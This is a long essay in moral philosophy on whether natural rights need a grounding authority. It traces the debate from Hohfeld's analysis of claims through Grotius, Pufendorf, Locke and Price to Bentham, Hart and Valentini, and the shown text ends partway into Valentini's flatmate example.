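# Whether Moral Rights Can Exist Without an Authority That Grounds Them

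## What a moral right is and what it would mean to ground one

A moral right is a claim that one party holds against another, who owes the holder a matching duty. If a woman has a moral right not to be hit by her neighbour, the neighbour owes her a duty not to hit her. A natural right is a moral right that exists whether or not any law, custom or institution recognises it. People appeal to natural rights whenever they say that a government violated its subjects' rights by enforcing its own laws, and many of them do not believe that a god gave anyone those rights. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century over whether these views can be defended together. If neither a god nor a government makes it true that a person has a right, then either something else does, or it is true without anything making it true, or it is false.

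### Claims and the duties that match them

The word "right" covers several things, and the usual way of sorting them comes from Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist. Hohfeld wrote about law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* recounts, he found four different positions that lawyers called by the one name: claim, privilege, power and immunity. Philosophers have since carried the scheme over to morality. Its definition of a claim, or claim-right, is this:

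A has a claim against B that B do X if and only if B owes A a duty to do X.

The claim and the duty are the same relation, described from each party's side. If an employee has a claim to her wages, her employer owes her the duty to pay them. A duty can also be to refrain from doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of a child's claim against abuse, which does not arise from a contract and holds against every other person.

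The other three positions are privileges, powers and immunities. Someone who finds a shell on a beach has a privilege to pick it up, which means only that she has no duty not to. Another walker who gets there first does not wrong her. A power is an ability to change such positions. Someone who makes a promise, for example, gives the recipient a claim. A person has an immunity when someone else lacks the power to change her position. For example, the United States Congress cannot impose on citizens a duty to kneel daily before a cross. The dispute about what rights rest on is mostly about claims, because claims are the positions that put other people under a duty to the holder.

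Some duties are not owed to anybody, so no right corresponds to them. Well-off people may have a duty to give some of their money to charity, for example, but no particular poor person can say that the money was due to him. *There are no natural rights* (Valentini 2017) offers a second case, in which a passer-by ought to help an elderly woman across the street, although it would be out of place for her to order him to. Valentini defines a right as the standing to demand that someone perform a duty, and concludes that the woman has no right to the help. This case is easier to dispute than the charity case, because a critic could answer that the passer-by does owe the help to the woman. Hohfeld's formula would then give her a claim whether or not she may order him to help.

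Philosophers call a duty owed to someone in particular a directed duty. Breaking any duty may be wrong, but breaking a directed duty also wrongs the person it was owed to, and whoever breaks it normally owes that person an apology or compensation.

Moral rights differ from legal and customary rights in why the holder has them. In the encyclopedia's wording, moral reasons ground moral rights, a society's laws give rise to legal rights, and customary rights exist by local convention. Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, says instead that people have moral rights prior to positive law, meaning the law that human institutions make, and have legal rights only as a result of it. That wording already assumes the natural rights view, so anyone who thinks that moral rights depend on law or custom needs the encyclopedia's. On either wording, a person can have both a moral and a legal right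 to the same thing, such as wages under a fair contract, or have one without the other. The law of the American South before the Civil War gave slaveholders legal rights over the people they enslaved, but few people now would say that the slaveholders had any matching moral right.

### The hermit

In *Is Wealth Redistribution a Rights Violation?*, Huemer (2017) describes a hermit who lives alone in a simple hut he built in a remote wilderness, outside any government's jurisdiction. A visitor arrives and, over the hermit's loud protests, spends the night in the hut, eats some of the food the hermit has grown and gathered, and paints the hut lime green. The visitor needs none of this and does it for fun. Huemer uses the story to argue against the view that property rights depend entirely on government-made law. If that view were true, the visitor would have as much right to do these things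 as the hermit has. Huemer deliberately kept the intrusions small because, he argues, no general rule forbids causing such slight harms, so the wrongness seems to come from a claim that the hermit has on his things. A 2024 post on the economics website Econlib modified the case by supposing that no social conventions hold in the wilderness either.

Property raises separate disputes about how anyone comes to own a clearing in a forest, so suppose instead that the visitor beats the hermit and breaks his arm. If people have any natural rights, they surely have a right against this. The drawback of this example is that a broken arm is a serious harm, so a general duty not to cause harm might explain why the beating was wrong without any mention of a right.

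If a falling branch breaks the hermit's arm, that is bad, but nobody has done wrong. Suppose instead that the visitor breaks it, and that this is wrong only because it adds to the suffering in the world, which everyone has a duty to keep down. The visitor has then acted wrongly, but he owed the hermit nothing in particular. Breaking the arm violates a right only if the visitor owed it to the hermit not to do so. In that case the hermit has a complaint that no bystander shares, and he could perhaps have released the visitor from the duty beforehand, for example by agreeing to a boxing match. An account of what grounds the right therefore has to explain why the duty is owed to the hermit, not just why injuries are bad or why inflicting them is wrong.

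The Econlib post suggests that much of the disagreement over rights before law may be verbal. It takes "the hermit has a right" to mean simply "it would be wrong to do this to the hermit", so anyone who admits the wrong has admitted the right. Some disagreements probably are verbal in this way, but the charity case shows why not all of them can be, since a rich person who gives nothing may act wrongly although no one has a right to the money. Someone who condemns the beating but denies that the hermit has a natural right may be denying that he could claim the duty not to beat him as owed to him.

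Having a right also does not settle what others may do in the end. A traveller about to freeze to death might be justified in breaking into the hermit's hut. Brink distinguishes contributory rights, which are weighty considerations that other considerations can outweigh, from resultant rights, which are the final verdict after everything has been weighed. If the hermit's right is contributory, the traveller overrides a right that still exists, but if it is resultant, the hermit had no right against that traveller on that night. Something about the hermit alone might suffice to ground a contributory right, whereas the ground of a resultant right would also have to include the traveller's need.

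### Four questions in one

"Where do rights come from?" can be a historical question about what caused people to believe in rights and to have a word for them. Intellectual historians once traced the first term for "a right" in the modern sense to John Locke, Thomas Hobbes and Hugo Grotius in the seventeenth century, and later traced it to William of Ockham in the fourteenth and perhaps to Gratian in the twelfth. Their research can date the word and the way of thinking but not rights themselves, since a thing can exist before anyone believes in it, as atoms did.

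Someone could use the same words to ask how anyone knows that the hermit has a right, which is a question about evidence and justification, or to ask who enforces it. In the wilderness, nobody enforces it except perhaps the hermit, by force.

The remaining question is what makes it true that the hermit has a right, if he has one. *Could Morality Have a Source?* (Heathwood 2012) distinguishes the question of what makes a moral claim true from the causal and epistemological questions. This is the question of grounding, and it is the one that divides believers in natural rights from their opponents. A single fact could still answer two of the four questions. For example, someone may hold that social recognition or enforcement is what makes a right exist. But that position needs an argument, and the observation that an unenforced right did the hermit little good does not supply one.

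### Ground, brute fact, necessity and supervenience

A ground is the fact or facts in virtue of which another fact holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) gives the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. On this occasion, their being on strike consists in their picketing. A dispute over pay and benefits, not the picketing, caused the strike. Picketing is also not the same thing as striking, since drivers can instead strike by following every safety rule so carefully that work slows to a crawl. Similarly, a bowl is brittle because of the bonds between its atoms, and a heap of sand exists because the grains do.

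Grounds can be partial. Picketing amounts to a strike only together with other facts, such as that the picketers work for the company. Law or custom might likewise ground a right only in part. Huemer, for example, thinks that some core of property is natural, but that only law or convention can settle how high an airliner must fly to avoid trespassing on the land below.

Chains of grounds are familiar in morality. Heathwood illustrates them with the theory of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century. On this theory, a man ought to drive his friend to the airport because he promised to, and the promise has this effect because of the principle that whoever promises to do something thereby has a duty to do it, though weightier duties may override it. Ross holds that nothing further makes the principle true.

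A fact that no other fact explains is a brute fact. Wielenberg (2009), in *In Defense of Non-Natural, Non-Theistic Moral Realism*, introduces the term by contrast with the fact that a bottle of water is about four feet above the ground, which is explained by its standing on a desk. The desk's location has an explanation too. If the explanations end somewhere, the fact at which they end is brute. People might still have excellent evidence for a brute fact, because calling it brute is a claim only about its explanation. Some philosophers deny that there are any brute facts, based on the principle of sufficient reason, which in its unrestricted form is the claim that every fact has an explanation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Principle of Sufficient Reason*).

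Whether a fact is necessary is a separate question from whether it has a ground. The bottle could have stood on the floor, so its height is a contingent fact. Two and two could not have made anything but four, so that fact is necessary. A necessary fact can still have a ground. On one view, every truck must be an artefact because being an artefact is part of what a truck is. A brute fact can also be contingent, as the universe's existence would be if the universe exists for no reason and might not have existed. So showing that cruelty for fun is wrong in every possible circumstance does not show that its wrongness lacks an explanation.

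One set of properties supervenes on another when no two things can differ in the first set without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must match the original in its colours and shapes, because these supervene on the microphysical make-up. The price does not supervene on it, since the forgery would fetch far less at auction.

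Most moral philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who embezzles money. Her act could not have been morally different unless something else about the situation had been different too. On a common version of this thesis, the other difference must be *natural*. A more cautious version requires only a *non-moral* difference, so a difference in what a god commands could count. On the cautious version, if two hermits in different valleys are alike in every non-moral respect, including their relations to everyone and everything around them, then either both have a right not to be attacked or neither does.

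Supervenience is a pattern, and showing that it holds does not identify a ground. The volume of a perfect sphere supervenes on its surface area, and the area supervenes on the volume, yet philosophers widely hold that two facts cannot ground each other. Being identical to oneself supervenes even on being an antique, because no two things ever differ in self-identity. Philosophers with rival accounts of rights can likewise agree that the two hermits either both have a given right or both lack it, and still disagree about why.

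### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call rights independent may mean that rights need no authority, meaning no agent or institution whose will, command or recognition makes them exist. Or they may mean that rights need no explanation, or that rights would exist even if there were no people. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone can accept the first and reject the other two. The brittle bowl is a fair model. Nobody had to decree that it be brittle, but its atomic bonds explain its brittleness, and that brittleness would not exist without the bowl. Likewise, the hermit might have his right because he can suffer, or because he has a life of his own to lead. That explanation would involve no authority, and there would still be no rights in a universe without persons or other holders of claims.

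In an empty universe nobody has a claim against anybody, but it might still be true that if people existed, each would owe it to the others not to attack them. A philosopher can therefore hold that there are no rights without people, but that the general principles behind rights are true whether or not anyone exists.

Bringing in an authority does not obviously remove the unexplained facts, either. Suppose that acts are obligatory because God commands them. Heathwood points out that this is itself a moral claim and asks what makes it true. A further command to obey God's commands would have force only if the claim were already true. He argues that theories based on human agreement or approval face the same difficulty, and concludes that anyone who believes in moral truths must accept at least one that has no ground. If he is right, whether rights need an authority is a separate question from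 whether any moral truth lacks a ground, and a person can answer yes to both.

### The candidate answers

Several kinds of fact could make it true that the hermit has a right. One is the will or command of a god. Another is a social fact, such as the law of a state, the recognition of a community, or an agreement that people have made or would make under suitable conditions. Some philosophers appeal to attitudes, either ordinary human approval and disapproval or the reactions of an ideally informed and impartial observer. Others cite the hermit's interests, his capacity to choose and act, or the kind of creature he is. A related proposal is that rights are emergent properties of persons, meaning that a person has them because of his parts and their organisation, although none of the parts has them. Others hold that the explanation ends in basic moral facts that nothing further grounds. Some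 compare moral truths to those of arithmetic, which seem to be true without anyone having made them true. Finally, some philosophers say there is nothing to ground, because no one, including the hermit, has moral rights.

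## Whether natural rights need a lawgiver, from Grotius to Price (1625–1758)

One of the oldest explanations of the hermit's right is that a god wills it, and the standard objection is nearly as old. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, from the early fourth century BC, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can likewise ask whether a god grants people rights because they ought to have them, or whether they ought to have them because a god grants them.

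### What each answer costs

If people ought to have rights only because a god grants them, then the god had no moral reason to give the hermit a right against being beaten rather than give the visitor a right to beat him. Morrissey (2017), in *Plato's Euthyphro reflects dilemma about rights*, observes that on this kind of answer God could be pleased with the most horrible actions. Praising the god as just would also be empty, since whatever he granted would have been just.

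If the god instead grants rights because people ought to have them, then there is a moral standard that the god did not make. Voluntarists, who trace morality to God's will, object that no such standard could bind an omnipotent being. In the Online Library of Liberty's *God, Grotius, and Moral Truth*, Mack compares such a standard, on their view, to an enchilada too hot for God to eat. The god's grant may still be necessary, though the standard makes it look unnecessary. A parliament may have excellent reasons to give women the vote, but women have no legal vote until it acts. Similarly, a god might have excellent reasons to give the hermit a right, but the hermit would lack that right until the god granted it. Anyone who argues this has to explain why good reasons not to beat the hermit don't amount to a right.

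Morrissey prefers a solution he finds in the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. On this view, God is by nature rational and good, so he could never will that evil be good, and the standard he follows is not outside him. This answers the worry that God's commands are arbitrary, but it rests morality on God's nature and so gives up the claim that his commands make things right.

### Grotius and the supposition that there is no God

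In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1583–1645) distinguishes several meanings of "right". In one of them, a right is "a moral quality annexed to the person" that entitles the person to have or do something. Grotius calls this quality a faculty when it is perfect, and his examples include people's power over themselves, ownership, and a creditor's power to demand a debt. He calls it an aptitude when it is imperfect. An aptitude makes someone a fitting recipient of a thing but gives him no power to demand it. For example, a poor man may be a fitter recipient of a gift than a rich man. Darwall (2023), in *Grotius*, identifies the perfect rights with what philosophers now call claim-rights. Grotius's list of perfect rights also includes a master's power over his slaves, which few modern believers in natural rights would accept.

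Grotius explains where rights come from in *The Preliminary Discourse Concerning the Certainty of Right*, the introduction to the same treatise. His opponent is Carneades, an ancient sceptic who argued that nature drives every animal to seek its own advantage, so justice either does not exist or is foolish. Grotius replies that human beings also desire to live peacefully with their own kind, and that they alone have speech and can act on general principles. He calls this sociability "the Fountain of Right" and derives from it duties to leave other people's belongings alone, return what one has of theirs, keep promises and repair damage.

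Grotius's most famous remark is that all of this "would take place" even if we granted that there is no God or that God takes no care of human affairs, though he adds that nobody could grant this without the greatest wickedness. The Latin is more cautious than this translation, because in it what he has said would have only "some place" (*locum aliquem*) on that supposition.

Grotius did not doubt that God exists and made human beings. He says that natural law may be ascribed to God, because God chose to give people the principles it flows from. He also treats God's free will as a second source of right, alongside nature, and accepts that what God's revealed laws require is just because God wills it. His claim about natural law is therefore that God created sociable creatures, but their nature is what makes it wrong to rob them. He adds that God could no more change this than make two and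 two something other than four.

Grotius does allow that if God commands someone to take a life, the killing is not murder, because God is the sovereign lord of our lives. The law against murder stays the same, but the killing no longer falls under it, just as a creditor can forgive a debt without changing the law of debt. By the same reasoning, God could presumably authorise the visitor to break the hermit's arm.

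Scholars disagree about how secular and how new all this was. Darwall reports that Terence Irwin, a historian of ethics, sees little in it beyond the views of Aquinas and other followers of Aristotle, while J. B. Schneewind finds the novelty in Grotius's confrontation with scepticism. Another historian, Richard Tuck, notes that the first edition was more direct than the later ones, in which Grotius says that acts unsuitable to a rational nature are *consequently* forbidden by God. An essay from the Online Library of Liberty (2014) adds that Grotius inserted a phrase about law "instituted by Divine Commands" in 1631, apparently to placate officials who might let him come home from exile. These changes do not seem to alter the order of explanation, since, as Darwall points out, Grotius still calls the acts obligatory or unlawful in themselves in the later text, and infers from this what God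 must command.

Schmidtz, in *Moral Rights*, offers a quite different secular reading, in which communities create all rights, and the natural ones are those that a community has good reason to recognise because they help it to thrive in peace. This fits Grotius's emphasis on sociability but is hard to reconcile with his text. He says that everyone had a right to use what he found unoccupied before there was any property, and a right to avenge his injuries by force before there were laws.

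### Pufendorf: rights as something a will adds

Francisco Suárez, a Spanish theologian of the generation before Grotius, distinguished law from counsel. Counsel gives someone good reasons to act, while law requires the act and makes him accountable if he fails to do it. Suárez thought that lying was wrong in itself, but that only God's command could oblige people not to lie. Grotius kept the distinction but did not make obligation depend on God's command, so he needed another account of why natural law binds people rather than merely advising them.

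Samuel Pufendorf (1632–1694), a German jurist, thought that no such account was possible. *Of the Law of Nature and of Nations* (Pufendorf 1672) begins by distinguishing natural things, whose qualities belong to their substance, from "moral entities" such as rights, obligations, offices and prices. God creates natural things, and intelligent beings add moral entities to them in order to guide conduct, by what Pufendorf calls imposition. A moral entity ceases to exist when the imposition ends, but the natural thing does not change. A man who becomes consul in Rome, for example, gets no wiser, and he loses none of his abilities when he leaves office.

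Some impositions are human and others divine. Pufendorf thinks that God imposed the condition of being human on everyone, together with certain duties and rights, and that each person has these rights from the beginning of life. Even an unborn child, in his view, has a right not to be hurt, and can complain of the injury later. These rights are natural because they do not depend on any human law or custom, but they do depend on God's authority.

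Pufendorf gives several arguments that nothing is right or wrong before a superior commands it. One relies on defining good and bad acts as those that agree or disagree with a law, and a law as a superior's command. Grotius would reject the second definition. Another argument is that animals blamelessly do what would be wicked in a human being. The physical motions may be the same, so Pufendorf concludes that the wickedness must come from a law that applies only to people. But people, unlike animals, can also understand what they are doing to someone else, and this could explain the difference without a command. Pufendorf considers this suggestion and replies, but does not show, that reason without law would only make people cleverer animals, as unable to detect morality as a man born blind is to judge colours.

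Pufendorf has a better answer to Aristotle's claim that words like "theft" and "murder" name things that are bad in themselves. He says theft is wrong by definition because it means taking what the law has assigned to someone else. Without the law, there would only be a man picking up an object that another man had meant to use. This is plausible for property, but less so for the hermit's arm, which seems to be his without anyone having assigned it to him.

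His remaining argument is that God was free to give human beings any nature he liked, so whatever follows from their nature follows from God's choice. Human morality is then necessary only on the assumption that God made people as they are. But Grotius could accept this, because his remark also takes human nature as given. That God was free to create sociable beings or not does not show that, once he had created them, he was free to decide whether beating one of them for fun would wrong anyone.

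### Leibniz's objection and Barbeyrac's defence

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, attacked Pufendorf's principles in a letter published anonymously in 1709. Jean Barbeyrac (1674–1744), a French Protestant refugee who translated both Grotius and Pufendorf, divided the letter into twenty paragraphs and answered each one. The exchange is in Pufendorf and Barbeyrac's *The Whole Duty of Man According to the Law of Nature*.

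Leibniz argues that if all duty comes from a superior, then those who have no superior have no duties. Yet a sovereign who robs and tortures his subjects on a whim acts unjustly. Appealing to God as the sovereign's superior does not solve the problem, because God has no superior and people still praise him for being just. God's justice must therefore follow some rule that nobody commanded. Leibniz finds this rule in eternal truths, which God understands but did not choose, and says that the rules of justice are founded in the nature of things no less than the principles of arithmetic and geometry are.

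He also asks what obliges anyone to obey a superior if all obligation comes from a superior's command. Strength alone cannot create that obligation, or a robber's victim would have a duty to hand over his purse. Pufendorf agreed that a genuine superior needs just grounds for his authority as well as the power to punish. Leibniz replies that this makes the account circular, because justice would come only from a superior's commands, yet nobody would be a superior without just grounds.

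Barbeyrac concedes that the content of natural law is "grounded in the very nature of things", and that God could not prescribe the opposite without contradicting himself. So God could not have granted the visitor a right to beat people for fun, and the charge of arbitrariness fails. But in his view, the nature of things shows only whether an act is fitting, and the will of a superior is needed to make the fitting act a duty. God is just without having any duty to be, since his nature makes it impossible for him to act otherwise, but human beings have to acquire justice and need something outside them to impose it.

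He supports the last step with an argument from his notes to Grotius, as described in the second part of the Online Library of Liberty's *God, Grotius, and Moral Truth*. If a man were bound only by his own reason, he would be imposing the obligation on himself and could release himself whenever he pleased. So the obligation must come from somebody else.

This may be true of a duty that a man lays on himself, but the visitor owes his duty to the hermit, and only the hermit can release him from it. Barbeyrac has given a reason to think that an obligation needs a second party, but none to think that the second party could not be an equal. Darwall develops Grotius in this direction, taking sociability to mean that people already have the standing to make demands of one another. He admits that this goes well beyond what Grotius explicitly says, and a follower of Pufendorf would ask what gives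 people that standing.

Mack objects that God's command can only add a selfish reason for obeying, the prospect of heaven or hell, and that Barbeyrac himself denied that selfish reasons create obligations. Barbeyrac answers this in his reply to Leibniz by separating why someone is obliged from what will get him to act. He holds that rewards and punishments belong to the second question, and that people would have their duties without them, simply because the author of natural law imposed those duties.

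That answer means Pufendorf has to explain the lawgiver's authority without appealing to his power to punish. He appeals instead to God's "Right of Creation", which entitles the maker of human freedom to set its limits. It is hard to see how that right could itself be an imposition, because nobody stands above God to confer it, and God could not confer it on himself unless he already had the authority to do so. If it is not an imposition, at least one right exists that no will created, and Pufendorf is wrong that all moral entities come from imposition. He could still say that every *human* right depends on God, but he would then need to explain why a creator can have a right by nature and a hermit cannot.

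The lawgiver view still allows people to disobey governments. Barbeyrac taught that people must disobey even a legitimate sovereign when the sovereign's laws conflict with natural law, whatever they suffer for it.

### Locke and God's property

The English philosopher John Locke gave natural rights their best-known defence in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). In the second treatise, Locke says that human beings are God's property because God made them, and that they are made to last as long as God pleases, not as long as other people please. No one may therefore harm another in his life, health, liberty or possessions, even where there is no government.

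On this argument, the visitor who breaks the hermit's arm wrongs God, who owns the hermit, but nothing so far gives the hermit a complaint of his own. Locke supplies one by adding that every man has a property in his own person. Schmidtz explains that, when the two claims are combined, people belong to God, but among human beings each person alone may permit or refuse a use of his body. He is something like a tenant, who cannot burn the house down but can keep strangers out. So Locke denies that anyone may kill himself or sell himself into slavery.

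If God's ownership drops out, those two prohibitions lose their main support, and so does the argument that people may not destroy one another because they belong to somebody else. Locke's premise of equality remains, that creatures of the same species, born to the same faculties, are not naturally subject to one another. This shows that the visitor has no natural authority over the hermit, but not that he owes the hermit anything. Thomas Hobbes also began from natural equality in 1651, and he concluded that without a common power everyone is at liberty to do whatever he thinks will preserve him, even to another person's body.

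A secular follower of Locke therefore needs self-ownership, or something like it, as a separate premise. Schmidtz defends it by arguing that denying a woman's right to refuse a use of her body is more controversial than asserting it, less respectful, and less likely to keep the peace. Those are good reasons for a community to recognise the right, but they don't explain why she has it where no community does.

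The theological version also relies on an unexplained premise, that makers own what they make. God owns human beings, on this view, because he made them. His ownership depends on the premise, so Locke's God does not make it true by willing it. Heathwood quotes Locke's statement, from the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, that the "true ground of morality" can only be the will and law of God. But the argument from workmanship seems to need at least one moral truth that is not grounded in God's will and law.

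### Cudworth, Clarke and Price

Three British philosophers concluded that moral truths do not depend on any will, although all three were clergymen and believed that God knows these truths and acts on them. Ralph Cudworth's *Treatise Concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality* came out in 1731, more than forty years after his death. Cudworth argues that God can make a body triangular only by giving it the nature of a triangle. Likewise, no will can make an act just unless the act has the nature of justice. Commands create particular duties, but only because people already have a duty to obey whoever rightly commands them. Cudworth remarks that no one ever founded his authority on a law of his own making that others should obey him. If they had no duty to obey him already, that law could not give them one.

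In his 1705 lectures, Samuel Clarke holds that the relations between persons make some ways of treating them fit and others unfit, much as the relations between figures make some equal and others unequal. If I judge it unreasonable for another person to do something to me, I thereby declare it unreasonable for me to do the same to him in a like case. Clarke says that denying this is like granting that two and three equal five but denying that five equals two and three. The visitor who would protest at having his own arm broken therefore contradicts himself when he breaks the hermit's. Clarke also rejects Barbeyrac's distinction between what is fitting and what is obligatory. He holds that a person who sees that an act is fit for him to do is already obligated in the strictest sense, and that rewards and punishments only add a motive.

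Richard Price, a Welsh minister, gave the position its fullest statement in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758). He argues that if "right" meant only "commanded by God", then saying that it is right to obey God would mean only that obeying him is obeying him. Price thinks that rightness is a real characteristic of actions, which the understanding perceives but cannot define in other terms. Acts, like triangles, are what they are by nature and not by anyone's decree. He holds that this is true even of promises, which may seem to be an exception because a person's own will turns an indifferent act into a duty. On his account, the promise changes the act by making it a case of keeping one's word, but does not change the principle that one should keep it.

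The comparison with geometry does not settle whether morality needs a lawgiver. Pufendorf also thought that people could prove moral conclusions as rigorously as mathematical ones. He pointed out that a mathematician can prove that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles without asking whether any triangle has to exist, and he insisted that moral science would be just as certain even if all morality depended on imposition. Locke likewise thought that morality could be demonstrated, though he traced it to God's will. So the rationalists need to show not only that moral truths are certain, but also that no will could have made them different.

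Pufendorf had already objected that two and two must make four because "two and two" and "four" are names for the same thing, and that the wrongness of an act is not like that. He has a point, since someone who says that the visitor did the hermit no wrong does not seem to be misusing words. Clarke's argument from consistency does not answer the objection, because a visitor who thought it reasonable for stronger people to beat him too would not be contradicting himself. Price can answer that some necessary truths are not true by definition and that people simply see them. His best example was the axioms of geometry, but in the next century mathematicians described consistent geometries in which one of Euclid's axioms is false and the angles of a triangle do not add up to two right angles.

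## Rights as products of law and social recognition, from Bentham to Valentini

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, denied that people have rights before any human law, which most of the writers who disputed whether rights need God had accepted. His *Critique of the Doctrine of Inalienable, Natural Rights* attacks the declaration of rights that the French National Assembly issued during the Revolution. In its second article, the Assembly declared that every political association exists to preserve "natural and imprescriptible" rights to liberty, property, security and resistance to oppression. An imprescriptible right is one that no government can abolish. Bentham calls natural rights nonsense and imprescriptible ones "nonsense upon stilts".

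### Bentham on wanting a right and having one

MULS's *Human Rights* quotes Bentham's claim that right is "the child of law". He meant that real laws produce real rights, while imaginary laws of nature produce only imaginary ones. He accepted that people without laws have an excellent reason to want rights, since they are insecure and miserable without them. But a reason for wanting a right is not itself a right, just as "hunger is not bread", and he thought believers in natural rights confuse the two.

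Some defenders of natural rights infer that a right exists from the need for it. They might argue, for example, that a hermit has a right not to be beaten because he would be much worse off without one. Bentham rejects this inference when he says that "hunger is not bread". But someone can believe that a visitor owed it to the hermit not to break his arm without inferring this from anyone's needs or wishes. Bentham therefore needs a separate argument that only law can create rights.

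Bentham offers the inhabitants of New South Wales as evidence. He says they have no habit of obedience, so they have no government, and hence no laws, rights or property. This was wrong about Aboriginal Australians, who had customary laws. Even if it had been right, it would have shown only that nobody there enforced or recognised any rights, and the dispute is about whether people can have rights without enforcement or recognition.

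Bentham also argues that if no government can destroy natural rights, they cannot need a government to preserve them. This confuses cancelling a right with violating it. If the hermit's right is imprescriptible, he has what Hohfeld called an immunity, so no government has the power to release other people from their duty not to beat him. People can still beat him, and a government might preserve his right in the ordinary sense by stopping them.

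Bentham held that a government should maintain a legal right for as long as the right benefits society and abolish it when it does not. He feared that people who believed in rights that no law could abolish would rebel against every government, including the one the revolutionaries were setting up. That is a reason to discourage the belief, but it does not show that the belief is false.

Bentham also implies that governors have a moral duty to make their subjects happy, however their government came about, even though no law imposes that duty. So he denies that rights exist before law but accepts at least one duty that does, and later writers who trace rights to law or custom have mostly done the same.

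### The slave whose rights nobody recognised

The usual objection is that if rights depend on recognition, a slave whose society recognised no right against enslavement had no such right for his master to violate. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, holds that some rights are prior to law. She says that we can easily imagine a legal system which gives Jews or black people no right against being killed, and that such a system is "grossly defective". Bentham could agree, but he would say that the defect is the misery the system causes.

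L. W. Sumner gives a similar answer in *The Moral Foundation of Rights* (1987). As Valentini summarises the book, Sumner follows Bentham in calling natural rights incoherent but accepts moral rights. They exist only where a society recognises them, and good consequences justify the practice of recognising them. On a view like this, slavery is a bad state of affairs because of its consequences, which are also the reason to create rights against it. But a sum of good and bad consequences does not explain why the slave seems to have a complaint that a distressed onlooker lacks.

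The American philosopher Derrick Darby argues in *Rights, Race, and Recognition* (2009) that all rights are products of social recognition. He described the view in an interview with Marshall, *keeping it real the colour of mind*. In his view, a person has a right only if a society prescribes, maintains and enforces some way for that person to act or be treated. The recognition does not have to be legal, and the holder does not have to be a person, so a tree, a monument or Darby's French mastiff could have rights.

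Darby came to this view by testing theories of rights against the experience of black Americans, whom Chief Justice Taney described in the Dred Scott case as having no rights. He asks what sense it makes to say that people have rights if having them makes no difference to how others treat them. A believer in natural rights can answer that it makes a difference to how others *ought* to treat them. Calling slavery a violation then means that the slaves did not get what they were due, just as a debt is still owed when it goes unpaid. Darby could reply that an unpaid debt exists only because people generally recognise and enforce debts.

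Darby answers the objection about slavery by arguing that critics of slavery never needed natural rights. They could appeal to God, utility or virtue, or to rights that people recognise but the law does not. Saying that slaves had no rights does not imply that anyone was justified in enslaving them. Darby sees being a rightholder as a status that people have to fight for and can lose. He adds that he never persuaded two of his toughest critics, Charles Mills and David Lyons.

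His answer shows that someone can condemn slavery without believing in natural rights, but it leaves open whose recognition counts. Many slaves and abolitionists thought slaves had a right to be free. If their recognition was enough, the slaves had the right, but they would have lost it if they and their allies had been browbeaten into accepting slavery. If it was not enough, because they could not enforce anything, then whether a slave had a right depended on who was stronger.

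### Hart's argument from any right to a natural one

In *Are there any natural rights?*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1955) tries to derive a natural right from rights that almost everyone accepts. He argues that if there are any moral rights, there is at least one natural right, the equal right of all to be free. Under this right, every adult capable of choice may do anything that does not coerce, restrain or aim to injure others, and others may not coerce or restrain that adult except to prevent coercion or restraint.

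For Hart, to have a right is to have a justification for controlling someone else's freedom. Michael Green's Pomona College lecture notes, *Hart on Natural Rights*, explain how Hart derives a natural right from this. Hart thinks we would not need a justification for controlling other people unless they had a right to be free when we lack one. He then looks at the justifications people actually give. Someone who has received a promise may control what the promiser does because the promiser voluntarily gave up some freedom. People who have restricted themselves by the rules of a joint undertaking may demand the same restraint from others who have benefited, because this makes everyone's freedom equal again. People who claim a general right, such as freedom of speech, appeal directly to the equal right to be free.

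Hart's conclusion is conditional, so it does not refute someone who denies that there are any moral rights, as Pomona College's notes also point out. Hart accepts that a moral code could, without contradiction, consist entirely of prescriptions and have no notion of rights. Bentham could therefore accept the whole argument and still deny that there are natural rights. The argument is a problem only for people who, like Sumner and Darby, accept moral rights but reject natural ones.

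Green doubts that it works even against them, because he does not see why the freedom has to be equal. A lord and a serf can exchange promises, and each must have had some freedom to give up, but not necessarily the same amount. Hart discusses the related case of a racist who claims a right to the obedience of a person of another race. Hart says the racist is not really claiming a right, because the obedience would be due to any member of the racist's race, and nothing explains why it is due to him in particular. But as Green says, people who claim general rights also rely only on belonging to a group, the human race. Harris (1972), in *Hart on Natural Rights*, concludes that Hart's thesis is untenable as it stands, and that nobody could repair it without taking up a particular moral position. Adding the premise that people are naturally equal would be a repair of this kind.

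A man who promises to mow a lawn must have had no duty to mow it already, or the promise would add little. His earlier freedom is therefore only a privilege, which puts nobody else under a duty, so Hart needs the further claim that coercing people requires a justification. If it does, everyone has a duty not to coerce others without one, but it takes another step to show that each person has a right that others fulfil that duty. The political philosopher Laura Valentini denies that this step can be taken without social norms.

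### Anna, Becky and the dishes

Valentini (2017) accepts that there are natural duties but argues that there are no natural rights. Her definition of a right includes the standing to demand, which covers not only speech but also threatening sanctions and, as a last resort, using force. She calls this "bossing others around". People can have this standing even when it would be wrong to use it. For example, a lender may still have the right to demand back a pencil that her friend has innocently forgotten to return, but she ought not to demand it if she does not care about the pencil and the demand would embarrass him terribly.

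Her main case is about two flatmates, Anna and Becky, who have shared the housework under a fair rota for over a year. Tonight it is Anna's turn to do the dishes, but she is weak and feverish. Becky notices, has nothing better to do, and decides she ought to do them instead. As Becky heads for the kitchen, Anna orders her to do the dishes. Becky is taken aback and wonders who Anna thinks she is to demand this.

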